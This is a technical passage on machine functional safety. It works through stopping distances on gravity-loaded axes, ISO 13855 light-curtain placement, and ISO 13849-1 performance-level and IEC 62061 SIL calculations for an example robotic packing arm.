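Gravity changes the comparison between categories 0 and 1. Friction eventually stops a machine that loses power on a horizontal axis, but a load on a vertical axis can fall and speed up. The stopping-distance formula then no longer applies, because there is no deceleration. Jointed-arm robots can have this problem, as well as lifts and hoists. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), an information sheet from the German accident insurers' association, includes such robots among the machines concerned, and the packing arm's shoulder has to carry the weight of the arm and the box.

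Such axes usually have a spring-applied brake. Springs press the brake closed, and electricity, compressed air or hydraulic pressure holds it open while the machine runs. A power cut therefore closes the brake, just as a broken wire in the button's circuit stops the arm.

The brake takes time to close, and the load falls in the meantime. Suppose a vertical axis is lowering a box at 2 metres per second and the reaction time is again 0.1 seconds. In a category 0 stop, the motor loses its torque and the brake takes another 0.1 seconds to grip. Without friction, the box speeds up to almost 3 metres per second. If the brake then slows it at 5 m/s², the box travels about 1.3 metres in all. A motor strong enough to slow the box at 10 m/s² would stop it in 0.4 metres, and the brake would only have to hold it afterwards.

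If the drive removes the torque and starts closing the brake at the same moment at the end of a category 1 stop, the stationary box drops about 5 centimetres before the brake grips. Closing the brake slightly before STO avoids this. A suspended load can also sag at restart, so in Lenze's example the brake stays closed for 100 milliseconds after STO ends.

DGUV recommends category 1 for emergency stops on vertical axes where the risk assessment permits it, because frequent stops on the mechanical brake wear it out. Wear or oil can reduce a brake's grip until the load slips. Safe brake control (SBC) makes sure that the brake receives the right signal, but it does not prevent this loss of grip.

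Only a test of the brake itself can reveal such a fault. Typically, the machine moves to a safe position, closes the brake and applies a known torque against it. DGUV wants an automatic test of this kind at least every eight hours or once per shift, although a machine behind locked doors may run it just before the doors unlock. The test shows that the brake can hold a stationary load but not how quickly it can stop a moving one, so a brake that passes may still let the load travel slightly further in an emergency.

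DGUV considers a single brake with regular tests sufficient if people only reach under the axis briefly. If they have to work underneath it, for example to load parts, DGUV calls for a redundant device that keeps the axis from falling even if one brake fails.

According to IFA, the safety calculation under ISO 13849-1 covers the control system of most machines as far as the contactor or valve and leaves out the motor. Designers also have to include the motor or brake if its failure could let a load fall.

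### How far away a safeguard must be

Stopping time also determines how far from a machine to put safeguards such as light curtains. A light curtain around the packing arm triggers a protective stop when someone walks through it, but this does not protect the person if they can reach the arm before it stops. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the hazard zone and certain safeguards, including light curtains and pressure-sensitive mats. It does not cover emergency stop buttons, because they do not detect anyone's approach.

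Many engineers know the older form of the equation, S = K × T + C. The 2024 edition replaces it, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, with:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

- S is the separation distance in millimetres, and it must be at least 100.
- K is the speed at which a person approaches, either 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm or 1,600 mm/s for walking.
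- T is the total time in seconds from the moment the safeguard detects someone until the danger has ended, including a tolerance.
- D<sub>DS</sub> is the distance that part of the body can travel through or past the safeguard before it responds.
- Z is a supplement for factors such as measurement uncertainty and brakes that weaken with use.

D<sub>DS</sub> replaces C. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, designers now calculate D<sub>DS</sub> from how far a person could reach over, through and under the detection zone.

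For the packing arm, T is 0.3 seconds with braking, made up of 0.1 seconds of reaction time and 0.2 seconds to slow down from 2 metres per second. If D<sub>DS</sub> is 100 millimetres and Z, which includes all tolerances, is 50 millimetres, the distance with K at 2,000 is 750 millimetres. Because this is more than 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with K at 1,600, as long as the result is not below 500. The light curtain then has to stand at least 630 millimetres from the hazard zone.

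If the arm coasts instead, it takes one second to slow down, which raises T to 1.1 seconds and the distance to 1.91 metres. If the curtain is also meant to protect people when an SS1-t stop fails and the arm keeps its speed until the delay ends, T is 1.4 seconds and the distance is 2.39 metres. Better braking saves floor space only if the designer can rely on it.

For a fixed arm, the hazard zone is the space its moving parts can occupy. With a learning controller, nobody can list the arm's paths, so the designer should measure from its full reach unless mechanical stops or a safety function limit its movement. Any such limit has to allow for the distance the arm travels while stopping. A builder who knows every path of a programmed arm might argue for a zone smaller than its full reach.

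If the whole machine moves, the 2024 edition adds a term, S<sub>M</sub>, for the distance the hazard travels toward the person. For a vehicle with the same speed, reaction time and braking as the arm, and no acceleration during the reaction time, S<sub>M</sub> is 400 millimetres, the same distance the stopping-distance formula gives.

ISO's equation applies only to people aged 14 and over who walk or reach toward the machine, not to those who run, jump or fall toward it. It also does not cover loads that fall under gravity. If a type-C standard gives a distance, that distance takes precedence.

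Designers can calculate T or measure it, and if they measure it, they use the longest of ten results. Measurement is harder with a learned policy. The arm takes longer to stop when it is moving fast, extended and heavily loaded, and the policy may one day combine these conditions in a way that none of the ten tests covered. The tests should therefore use the worst combination the hardware allows, even if the policy has never produced it.

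### The emergency stop on a Universal Robots arm

Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* describes a category 1 emergency stop on a commercial robot arm. The operator presses the button on the teach pendant (a handheld control unit) or on an external device. The robot commands all its joints to stop and monitors them until they have all stopped. It then cuts power to the joint motors and to the electrical connections of the tool at the end of the arm.

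Electronics inside the pendant read the button and send its state to the robot's safety controller over a safety-rated data link, so the button does not interrupt the motor current directly. Universal Robots rates this emergency stop PL d, higher than the new default of PL c.

The tool loses power too, so a gripper that needs electricity to stay closed may drop its box. A builder can avoid this with a gripper that holds on without power. The robot's protective stop, by contrast, is a category 2 stop, so the motors keep their power, the tool is unaffected and the robot can later continue along the same path. If the robot detects a fault in one of its safety functions, it makes a category 0 or 1 stop instead.

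The same robot lets the user set a maximum stopping time and stopping distance. It continuously checks whether it could stop within both limits from its current movement, and slows down or stops if it could not. This is especially useful with a learned policy, because the limits work without anyone predicting which movements the network will command. Universal Robots considers periodic checks of stopping performance unnecessary when these limits are active.

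The limits have tolerances of 50 milliseconds and 40 millimetres. A designer who sets the stopping time to 0.3 seconds should therefore probably calculate the separation distance with 0.35 seconds, which moves the light curtain 80 millimetres farther from the arm.

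## Performance levels: calculating how often the stop may fail

A two-channel stop can still fail, for example if both contactors weld between checks or a voltage surge damages both channels at once. ISO 13849-1 gives designers a way to estimate how often this will happen. They first choose the stop's required performance level (PL<sub>r</sub>), then design the circuit, estimate the level it achieves and compare the two.

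The designer starts by writing down what the stop has to do. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the current edition calls for the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the expected frequency of use and the machine's behaviour when it loses energy, among other things. For the packing arm, the core of this specification might be: "When somebody presses the button, every joint comes to rest and the motors lose their torque within 0.4 seconds."

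### Choosing the required performance level

The standard's risk graph is based on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it. Each factor has two possible ratings.

| Injury | Exposure | Can people avoid harm? | Required PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or short | Possibly | a |
| Slight | Rare or short | Hardly | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Possibly | b |
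| Slight | Frequent or long | Hardly | c |
| Serious | Rare or short | Possibly | c |
| Serious | Rare or short | Hardly | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Possibly | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Hardly | e |

The packing arm could fracture someone's skull, so the injury counts as serious. The arm moves at 2 metres per second, which leaves workers little chance to dodge. If they only reach in for a few seconds to free a carton, their exposure is short and the graph gives PL d. If they worked beside the arm all day, it would give PL e.

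The 2023 edition gives more guidance on the question about avoiding harm. DGUV lists three factors that can each justify the answer "hardly" on their own: the danger arises too fast, people have no room to get away, or they cannot perceive it. Unskilled users and complicated operation count only when combined with other unfavourable factors. The difficulty of spotting a learned policy's wrong movements could therefore justify "hardly" by itself.

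The graph assumes that the hazardous event will happen. A designer who can show that it is unlikely may lower the required level by one step, but has to justify and document the decision. Justifying it is difficult with a learned policy. Months without an incident are some evidence, but they may be only weak evidence of how the policy will behave after its next round of training.

If a type-C standard specifies a level, the designer uses that level instead of the one from the graph. For the packing arm, the graph gives PL d. ISO 10218:2025 has the same default for a robot's protective stop, but its default for the emergency stop is one level lower, PL c.

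### The five architecture categories

An architecture category describes how a circuit is built to cope with faults. In the 2023 edition, each subsystem designed under the standard has its own category, so the packing arm's button and contactors can have different categories.

| Category | Structure | Effect of one dangerous fault | Highest possible PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel of suitable parts | The stop can fail | b |
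| 1 | One channel of well-tried parts | The stop can fail, but this is less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel, plus equipment that tests it | The stop can fail until a test finds the fault | d |
| 3 | Two channels with some fault detection | The stop still works, but undetected faults can build up | e |
| 4 | Two channels that detect almost every fault | The stop still works, even if undetected faults build up | e |

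Category 1 relies on well-tried components, which are simple parts with a long record, such as a direct-opening switch. DGUV notes that complex components do not qualify, which rules out microprocessors.

Designers may choose Category 2 to avoid the cost of a second channel, but the circuit must then either be tested at least 100 times as often as people use the stop or test itself at the moment of use, quickly enough to prevent the hazard. If workers press the packing arm's button once a week, the first option requires at least 5,200 tests a year, or about one every 100 minutes. Each test of a contactor would interrupt the arm's power. Baudoin and Bello therefore recommend avoiding Category 2 for electromechanical, pneumatic and hydraulic parts. Category 2 suits electronics, which can use test pulses.

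In Category 4, a build-up of undetected faults must not disable the stop, yet the calculation requires the checks to detect only 99 percent of dangerous failures. DGUV explains that designers may disregard undetected failures that are possible in theory but irrelevant in practice, provided they document this judgement and have it verified.

### How long the parts last

The mean time to dangerous failure, MTTF<sub>D</sub>, measures the reliability of a part or channel. An MTTF<sub>D</sub> of 100 years means that about one channel in a hundred fails dangerously in each year of normal service. It does not mean that a channel will last 100 years. In the standard, 3 to 10 years is low, 10 to 30 is medium and 30 to 100 is high.

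Contactors and buttons wear out with use, so their makers give a B<sub>10D</sub> value instead. This is the number of operations after which 10 percent of a sample have failed dangerously. If a part operates n times a year, it reaches that point after T<sub>10D</sub> = B<sub>10D</sub> / n years. Spreading the 10 percent evenly over this period gives a failure rate of 0.1 / T<sub>10D</sub> per year, and the MTTF<sub>D</sub> is its reciprocal:

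MTTF<sub>D</sub> = B<sub>10D</sub> / (0.1 × n)

The even spread is a simplification, because worn parts fail more often than new ones. It is acceptable only up to T<sub>10D</sub>, and the operator must replace the part by then.

Some makers publish only B<sub>10</sub>, which covers failures of every kind. Dividing it by the share of failures that are dangerous gives B<sub>10D</sub>. If the share is unknown, the designer assumes 50 percent, which makes B<sub>10D</sub> twice B<sub>10</sub>. A part with 20 percent dangerous failures has a B<sub>10D</sub> of five times B<sub>10</sub>, but according to DGUV, the operator must still replace it after twice B<sub>10</sub>.

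The formula is unsuitable for a button that people hardly ever press. With a B<sub>10D</sub> of 100,000 and one press a year, it gives an MTTF<sub>D</sub> of a million years. ISO warns that the formula is inappropriate for parts that operate very rarely, for example less than once a month, because wear is not their main cause of failure. Corrosion, dirt and cold welding can also make a button fail, regardless of how often it is pressed.

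A related limit applies to the whole standard, which covers only safety functions needed more than once a year. For functions needed less often, it refers designers to IEC 61508. An emergency stop in a quiet warehouse could easily be one of these.

To avoid implausible results, the calculation caps a channel's MTTF<sub>D</sub> at 100 years in Categories B to 3 and 2,500 years in Category 4, however good its parts are. ISO says the caps are meant to ensure that the higher performance levels require redundancy and testing, so that a designer cannot reach them by buying one excellent switch.

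Some older or unusual parts have no reliability data. For certain logic subsystems without such data, the 2023 edition lets designers assume an MTTF<sub>D</sub> of ten years per channel, or 30 in Category 1, but the result cannot exceed PL c.

### How many failures the checks detect

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. It counts as none below 60 percent, low from 60 percent, medium from 90 percent and high from 99 percent.

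A channel's coverage is an average weighted by failure rate, so an unchecked part lowers it most if that part fails often. Suppose one part causes 90 percent of a channel's dangerous failures, and the checks detect 99 percent of that part's dangerous failures. If nothing checks the other parts, the channel's coverage is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 percent, just short of medium.

The checks also have to run often enough. In one DGUV example, a comparison of two input signals, such as those from a button's two contacts, gets 99 percent credit only if it happens at least once a month, and no credit if it happens less than once a year. Under this guidance, the yearly press in Hauke and colleagues' PL e example would get less credit than a monthly one.

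Wiring several buttons in series lowers the diagnostic coverage through fault masking. Baudoin and Bello put the coverage at 99 percent or more if people can press only one button at a time. If they can press two at once, some makers of safety relays state 60 percent, which rules out PL e. With more than two buttons, Baudoin and Bello recommend assuming less than 60 percent. A builder who wants PL e for a packing line with four buttons should therefore connect each button to its own pair of inputs.

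### The common-cause score

A second channel is little help if one event disables both. For Categories 2, 3 and 4, designers therefore score their precautions against such common-cause failures, and the score must be at least 65 out of 100.

The packing arm gets 15 points for separate cable routes for the two channels, 15 for protection against excess voltage, 25 for protection against electromagnetic interference, and 10 for resistance to heat, shock and vibration. The total is exactly 65, even though both channels use the same type of contactor. Using different technologies in the two channels would add 20 points.

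A circuit gets either all the points for a measure or none. Baudoin and Bello give an example in which the input and the logic use well-tried components but the hydraulic valve at the output is not one, so the whole circuit loses the five points for that measure. The total score counts only as a pass or a fail, and the standard's simplified method uses the same 2 percent for common-cause failures whether a design has 65 points or 100.

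The points mainly prompt designers to think about what could damage both channels. DGUV says designers should assess this for expected use, including foreseeable misuse, and document the result. A designer can earn the points for separated cables and still miss their purpose by running both cables through a spot where forklifts regularly hit the wall.

### From the parts to a failure frequency

The category, MTTF<sub>D</sub>, diagnostic coverage and common-cause score together determine the PFH, which falls into one of these bands:

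| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,142 years |

Designers normally read the PFH from a table in Annex K of the standard, or use SISTEMA, a free program from IFA. A rough formula for two equal channels shows where the numbers come from:

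PFH ≈ βλ + (1 − DC) × λ² × T

Here λ is one channel's rate of dangerous failures per hour, or 1 / (8,760 × MTTF<sub>D</sub>), and β is the 2 percent for common-cause failures. T is the mission time, or how long the circuit is meant to stay in service. The simplified method sets it at 20 years, or 175,200 hours.

The first term counts events that disable both channels together, and the second counts separate failures. The chance that a given channel already has an undetected failure, averaged over the mission time, is about (1 − DC) × λ × T / 2. The second term multiplies this by λ, the rate at which the other channel fails, and doubles the result because either channel can fail first.

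In a single channel without tests, every dangerous failure disables the stop, so the PFH is λ. With MTTF<sub>D</sub> capped at 100 years, λ cannot fall below 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the PL c band. The circuit with one button and one contactor therefore cannot exceed PL c, however good its parts are.

To establish a performance level, the designer must achieve the required PFH and also meet the standard's requirements for the category, for software and for avoiding systematic failures, such as mistakes in the specification.

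### Calculating the packing arm's stop

Suppose the packing arm has a two-channel button, a safety PLC and two contactors in series. The button has a B<sub>10D</sub> of 100,000 operations, and somebody tests it once a week. Each contactor has a B<sub>10D</sub> of 1,300,000 operations, and the PLC opens both at the start of every shift, three times a day.

For the button, n is 52:

MTTF<sub>D</sub> = 100,000 / (0.1 × 52) = 19,231 years

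For each contactor, n is 3 × 365, or 1,095:

MTTF<sub>D</sub> = 1,300,000 / (0.1 × 1,095) = 11,872 years

If both subsystems meet the requirements of Category 4, with 99 percent diagnostic coverage and at least 65 points, the cap reduces both values to 2,500 years, so λ is 4.57 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Common-cause failures then contribute 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and separate failures contribute less than a hundredth of that.

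The PLC's maker supplies its PFH. Siemens' *Protective Door with Spring-loaded Interlocking with an S7-1500* (2021), an application example, gives 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor and the same for an output module. Assuming another 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module, the total is:

| Subsystem | PFH |
|---|---|
| Button | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Safety PLC | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Contactors | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole stop function | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

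This is better than PL e requires. Three-quarters of it comes from the PLC, so better contactors would make almost no difference.

The result depends heavily on the category. If the same button and contactors meet only Category 3, with 90 percent coverage, the cap falls to 100 years. Each of the two subsystems then has a PFH of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, and the PFH of the whole function is 9.7 × 10⁻⁸, about twelve times as high and barely within PL e. With 60 percent coverage, the function falls to PL d.

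The calculation must count every operation of a part, including those for other functions. Baudoin and Bello point out that a shared component may operate more often than the safety function under study. Suppose the learned policy often swings the arm too fast, and a speed monitor opens the same contactors in response every five minutes, day and night, or 105,120 times a year. Each contactor's MTTF<sub>D</sub> falls to 124 years, and the operator must replace it after about 12 years. The policy's behaviour has more than tripled the stop function's PFH, to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, though the function is still in PL e.

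The learned policy does not otherwise appear in the calculation, because its mistakes are not random hardware failures and have no B<sub>10D</sub> value. The calculation also leaves out a jammed button if the designer has excluded that fault, as the standards allow. The 2023 edition limits this practice, and DGUV reports that a subsystem cannot achieve PL e through fault exclusions alone.

### One door lock, two results

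The Siemens example is a guard door that stays locked until the machine behind it has stopped. Like an emergency stop, it combines a safety PLC with a switch that wears. Siemens calculates the PFH under both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, using the editions in force at the time.

The locking switch has a B<sub>10</sub> of one million operations, and 20 percent of its failures are dangerous, so its B<sub>10D</sub> is five million. At three operations a day, its MTTF<sub>D</sub> is 45,662 years. The controller checks the lock through a feedback contact, which gives at least 90 percent coverage.

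| | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| PFH of the safety PLC | 4.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| PFH of the lock | 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.50 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.25 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Rating | PL d | SIL 2 |

The lock's PFH is more than 900 times as high under ISO 13849-1 as under IEC 62061. Most of the difference comes from the cap, which cuts the MTTF<sub>D</sub> from 45,662 years to 100 and so raises the failure rate 457 times. The remaining factor of two probably comes from the Category 2 model, which also accounts for failures of the test equipment. IEC 62061 has no such cap, but it limits the safety integrity level directly according to the circuit's structure, so the lock reaches only SIL 2 despite its very low PFH.

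The two methods therefore give comparable grades, although they calculate them differently. The grades are more useful than the PFH figures for comparing products, because the PFH figures can differ by orders of magnitude for the same hardware.

Siemens also assigns the lock to Category 2, although the lock is electromechanical and Baudoin and Bello advise against Category 2 for electromechanical parts. Siemens argues that faults in the lock's control are detected immediately and that the chance of a fault at the moment someone tries to enter is negligible.

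### The figures that robot makers publish

Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* gives a PFH of 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ for the emergency stop on its robots, with PL e and Category 4. For the protective stop, it gives 1.78 × 10⁻⁷, with PL d and Category 3. By these figures, the emergency stop, which is the backup, is more reliable than the automatic protective stop, whereas the new ISO 10218 defaults require the protective stop to be more reliable. Both figures are better than those defaults require.

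Universal Robots says only that each of its safety functions has a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The company says it updated its PFH values to allow more design flexibility for the sake of its supply chain. The published limit may therefore leave room for substitute components, and a given robot may have a lower PFH. According to the company's *Safety FAQ*, TÜV Rheinland, a testing organisation, has certified all these functions to PL d, Category 3. Universal Robots aims to have its robots certified to ISO 10218-1:2025 by January 2027.

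A manufacturer's PFH figure covers only the robot. If a builder connects an external stop button through a safety PLC, the PFH values of the button and PLC are added to the robot's. The packing arm's button and PLC together contribute 6.9 × 10⁻⁹, so with them a Universal Robots arm would have a PFH of at most 1.87 × 10⁻⁷ and remain in PL d. Adding PFH values is also the preferred method in the 2023 edition.

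If some PFH values are unknown, the designer can use a table to combine the subsystems' performance levels. In the earlier edition that Baudoin and Bello cite, more than three PL e subsystems in series count as PL d. The table is based on the worst case for each subsystem, so adding known PFH values often gives a better result.

### What the number means for a fleet

At a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the stop function on a single machine running all year fails about once in a thousand years. But a company with 10,000 such machines accumulates 87.6 million machine-hours a year, so it should expect about nine dangerous failures annually.

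| Stop function | PFH | Expected failures a year in 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 263 |
| Upper limit of PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 88 |
| Universal Robots, upper limit | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 16 |
| Doosan Robotics, protective stop | 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ | 16 |
| Upper limit of PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 9 |
| Doosan Robotics, emergency stop | 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 |
| Packing arm in the example | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.7 |

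These are calculated values, not counts of failures in the field. Universal Robots says it has sold more than 100,000 robots. If 100,000 of them ran nonstop for a year and their emergency stops failed at the company's published limit, there would be about 158 dangerous failures. The true number is probably much lower, since few robots run around the clock and the actual failure rate may be below the limit.

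A failed stop does harm only if somebody then needs it. ISO interprets PFH as the average frequency with which a safety function fails to respond when needed. That fits a light curtain that people cross many times a day, because someone soon encounters the failure. A broken emergency stop may go unnoticed for months, and whether it does harm depends on whether a test or a real emergency reveals it first.

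Suppose each of the 10,000 machines has one real emergency a year. If nobody tests the buttons, each of the nine failures will go unnoticed until an emergency. If somebody tests every button once a week and takes faulty machines out of service, a failure lasts three and a half days on average. The chance of an emergency on that machine in that time is about 1 percent, so a stop somewhere in the fleet would fail in an emergency about once in 12 years. Without the tests, the PFH would also be higher, because more faults would stay hidden.

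The calculation treats failures as random and independent. If all 10,000 machines share the same mistake in their safety program, they may all fail in the same situation, and the PFH does not include that risk.

### What ISO/TR 13849-3 adds

The simplified method assumes fixed values for several quantities that vary between machines. In March 2026, ISO published ISO/TR 13849-3, a technical report with formulas that let designers enter their own values. Using the formulas instead of the table is optional.

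The formulas come from Markov models, which describe a system as a set of states and the fixed rates at which it moves between them. For a two-channel stop, the states could be "both channels work", "one channel has an undetected failure", "one channel has a detected failure" and "both channels have failed". The model uses the rates of failure, testing and repair to calculate the probability of each state over time, and then the average frequency of dangerous failures.

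The new formulas can be used with mission times other than 20 years, common-cause shares other than 2 percent, different test rates, and any ratio between the reliability of a channel and that of its test equipment. They also handle two channels of unequal quality directly, whereas the simplified method requires a designer to first replace the two MTTF<sub>D</sub> values with a single one.

The rough formula for two channels gives the packing arm's contactors a PFH of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ in Category 3, with 90 percent coverage, MTTF<sub>D</sub> capped at 100 years and a common-cause share of 2 percent. If the two contactors sit side by side in a hot, dusty cabinet and the true share is 10 percent, the PFH rises to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the contactors drop from PL e to PL d. Halving the mission time to ten years would only reduce the PFH to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, because most of the risk now comes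 from events that disable both contactors together.

Even with the new formulas, the caps on MTTF<sub>D</sub> still apply when a designer determines the performance level. The formulas assume constant failure rates and perfect repairs. ISO notes that test intervals longer than a year are not commonly regarded as acceptable, so a designer cannot use the added flexibility to justify leaving a button untested for five years.

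## Safety integrity levels and the failures that rates do not count

The PFH of the packing arm's stop covers parts that wear out or break, but not mistakes in the safety program. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, covers both. It sets limits on how often hardware may fail and rules for specifying, designing and programming the system. The result is a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

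### The four levels

A SIL applies to a single safety function, not to a whole system, as the software company itemis explains. The packing arm's emergency stop and protective stop can therefore have different levels. A drive with "SIL 3" on its data sheet can form part of a SIL 3 function, but the function reaches that level only if the button, logic and wiring are also good enough.

Each level has two scales, one for functions that people or machines need often and one for functions they rarely need.

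| SIL | Often needed: dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Rarely needed: average probability of failure on demand | PL with the same PFH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | b and c |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None |

PL a is too weak to correspond to any SIL.

Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, puts the line between low-demand and high-demand safety functions at one demand a year. On the low-demand scale, a SIL 2 function may fail at most once in 100 demands. The typical example is the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, which may run for years without needing it.

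The same hardware can earn different levels on the two scales. Suppose a single-channel stop fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and somebody tests it once a year. On the hourly scale that is SIL 1, at the very edge of SIL 2. On the low-demand scale, the average probability that the stop has already failed when somebody needs it is half the test interval times the failure rate:

10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.44%

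That is well inside SIL 2. The low-demand scale takes into account the chance that a test finds a failure before an emergency does, so the level depends on people doing the tests. If nobody tests the stop for 20 years, the probability that it fails when needed averages almost 9 percent, which is only SIL 1.

Machine builders normally use the hourly scale even for a rarely used emergency stop, because the stop often shares its output with a protective stop that operates every day, and because nobody can be sure in advance how often workers will press the button.

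The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) does not allow a target failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for any single system. IEC regards that figure as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

### What a level requires besides a low failure rate

The packing arm's stop has a PFH of 7.8 × 10⁻⁹, which is in the SIL 4 band, but nobody could sell it as SIL 4. According to Pilz's *IEC 62061*, the machinery standard requires each subsystem to have a low enough PFH, a suitable hardware structure and sufficient protection against systematic failures, which are failures that people build in by mistake. ABB makes the same point about the process industry, where showing that a function meets its SIL is "far more than a quantitative exercise".

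The rules on structure use two measures. Hardware fault tolerance (HFT) is the number of faults a subsystem can have and still do its job. A single contactor has an HFT of 0, and two in series have an HFT of 1. The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of all failures that are either safe in themselves, such as a contactor opening when it shouldn't, or dangerous but detected by automatic checks. Schneider Electric's *Hardware Fault Tolerance (HFT) and Safe Failure Fraction (SFF)* defines the SFF as safe failures divided by all failures, which gives no credit for detecting dangerous ones.

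In IEC 62061, the two measures together limit the SIL that a subsystem can reach:

| Safe failure fraction | HFT 0 | HFT 1 | HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not permitted, with exceptions | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |

This table explains the SIL 2 limit on the door lock in the Siemens example. The lock has an HFT of 0 and a safe failure fraction of about 98 percent, because 80 percent of its failures are safe and another 18 percent are dangerous but detected.

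If two relays have the same rate of dangerous failures but one also tends to open by accident, that one has the higher safe failure fraction. It therefore looks better in the table, although it protects people no better and stops production more often. The fraction is a useful check on optimistic failure data but a poor way to choose between products.

For systematic failures, IEC 61508 grades each element's systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4, according to how much confidence its development process justifies. A controller with SC 2 cannot carry out a SIL 3 function alone, however rarely its hardware fails. Two sufficiently independent SC 2 elements can together count as SC 3 if a mistake in one cannot disable the function. Two copies of the same controller running the same program do not qualify, because both contain the same mistakes.

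### How IEC 62061 applies SIL to machinery

IEC 62061 covers machines that people do not carry by hand during use, and its main requirements are for safety functions rated by dangerous failures per hour (IEC, 2021).

Designers usually find the required SIL by scoring the three factors in ISO 13849-1's risk graph, plus the likelihood of the hazardous event. Nobody can estimate that likelihood well for a learned policy, so the cautious choice is to score it high.

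The designer then divides the function into subsystems and finds the highest SIL that each can support. The current text calls this the subsystem's "maximum SIL", while older data sheets use SILCL. The function's SIL cannot exceed the lowest of these values, and the sum of the subsystems' PFH values must also fit the required level.

The packing arm's button and contactors each have an HFT of 1 and 99 percent diagnostic coverage, so each can support SIL 3. If the safety PLC has a SIL 3 certificate, the whole stop can reach SIL 3. The button and contactors add only about 0.3 × 10⁻⁹ to the PLC's 6.0 × 10⁻⁹, calculated without ISO's cap on MTTF<sub>D</sub> and with the same 2 percent for common-cause failures.

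IEC 62061 does not cover the design of complex programmable subsystems. A machine builder can put a certified safety PLC into a stop circuit and program it under this standard, but a company developing such a PLC needs IEC 61508. For the same reason, a builder cannot use IEC 62061 to rate a home-made computer that runs a neural network.

According to IEC, the 2021 edition extended the standard to non-electrical technologies, so the designer of a hydraulic press can now use it for the valves as well. IEC (2026) published a five-page second amendment in March.

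### Why a third channel helps so little

Suppose a stop has two channels, each of which fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Without automatic checks, a failed channel goes unnoticed until the next yearly test of both channels. If the failures are independent, the stop fails only when the second channel fails before a test has revealed the first failure. That happens about 9 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or once in 13,000 years.

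Real channels share a cabinet, a power supply and often a supplier. The beta factor (β) is the share of a channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other channel. The rough formula for two channels, slightly refined, then gives:

PFH ≈ ((1 − β) × λ)² × T + β × λ

Here λ is again one channel's failure rate, but T is the time between tests, 8,760 hours, instead of the mission time. With a β of 10 percent, independent double failures contribute about 7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and common-cause failures contribute 10⁻⁷, 14 times as much.

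The obvious remedy is a third channel, but it removes only the smaller part. The table compares it with other changes.

| Design | Independent failures | Common-cause failures | Total PFH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, β = 10% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three identical channels, β = 10% | 0.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two channels, tested monthly, β = 10% | 0.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
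| Two channels, β = 2% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 × 10⁻⁷ |

The third channel reduces the PFH by about 7 percent and leaves the stop in SIL 2. Cutting β to 2 percent reduces the PFH by almost three-quarters and brings it into the SIL 3 band. Designers can lower β with the kinds of measures that earn points in ISO's common-cause score, such as replacing one of the two contactors with STO.

The table slightly understates the benefit of a third channel, because some events that disable two channels will leave the third working. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 allows for this by halving β if any one of three channels can stop the machine. The PFH then falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is still higher than the PFH of two well-separated channels. Monthly tests hardly lower the PFH either, but they shorten the time a failure stays hidden.

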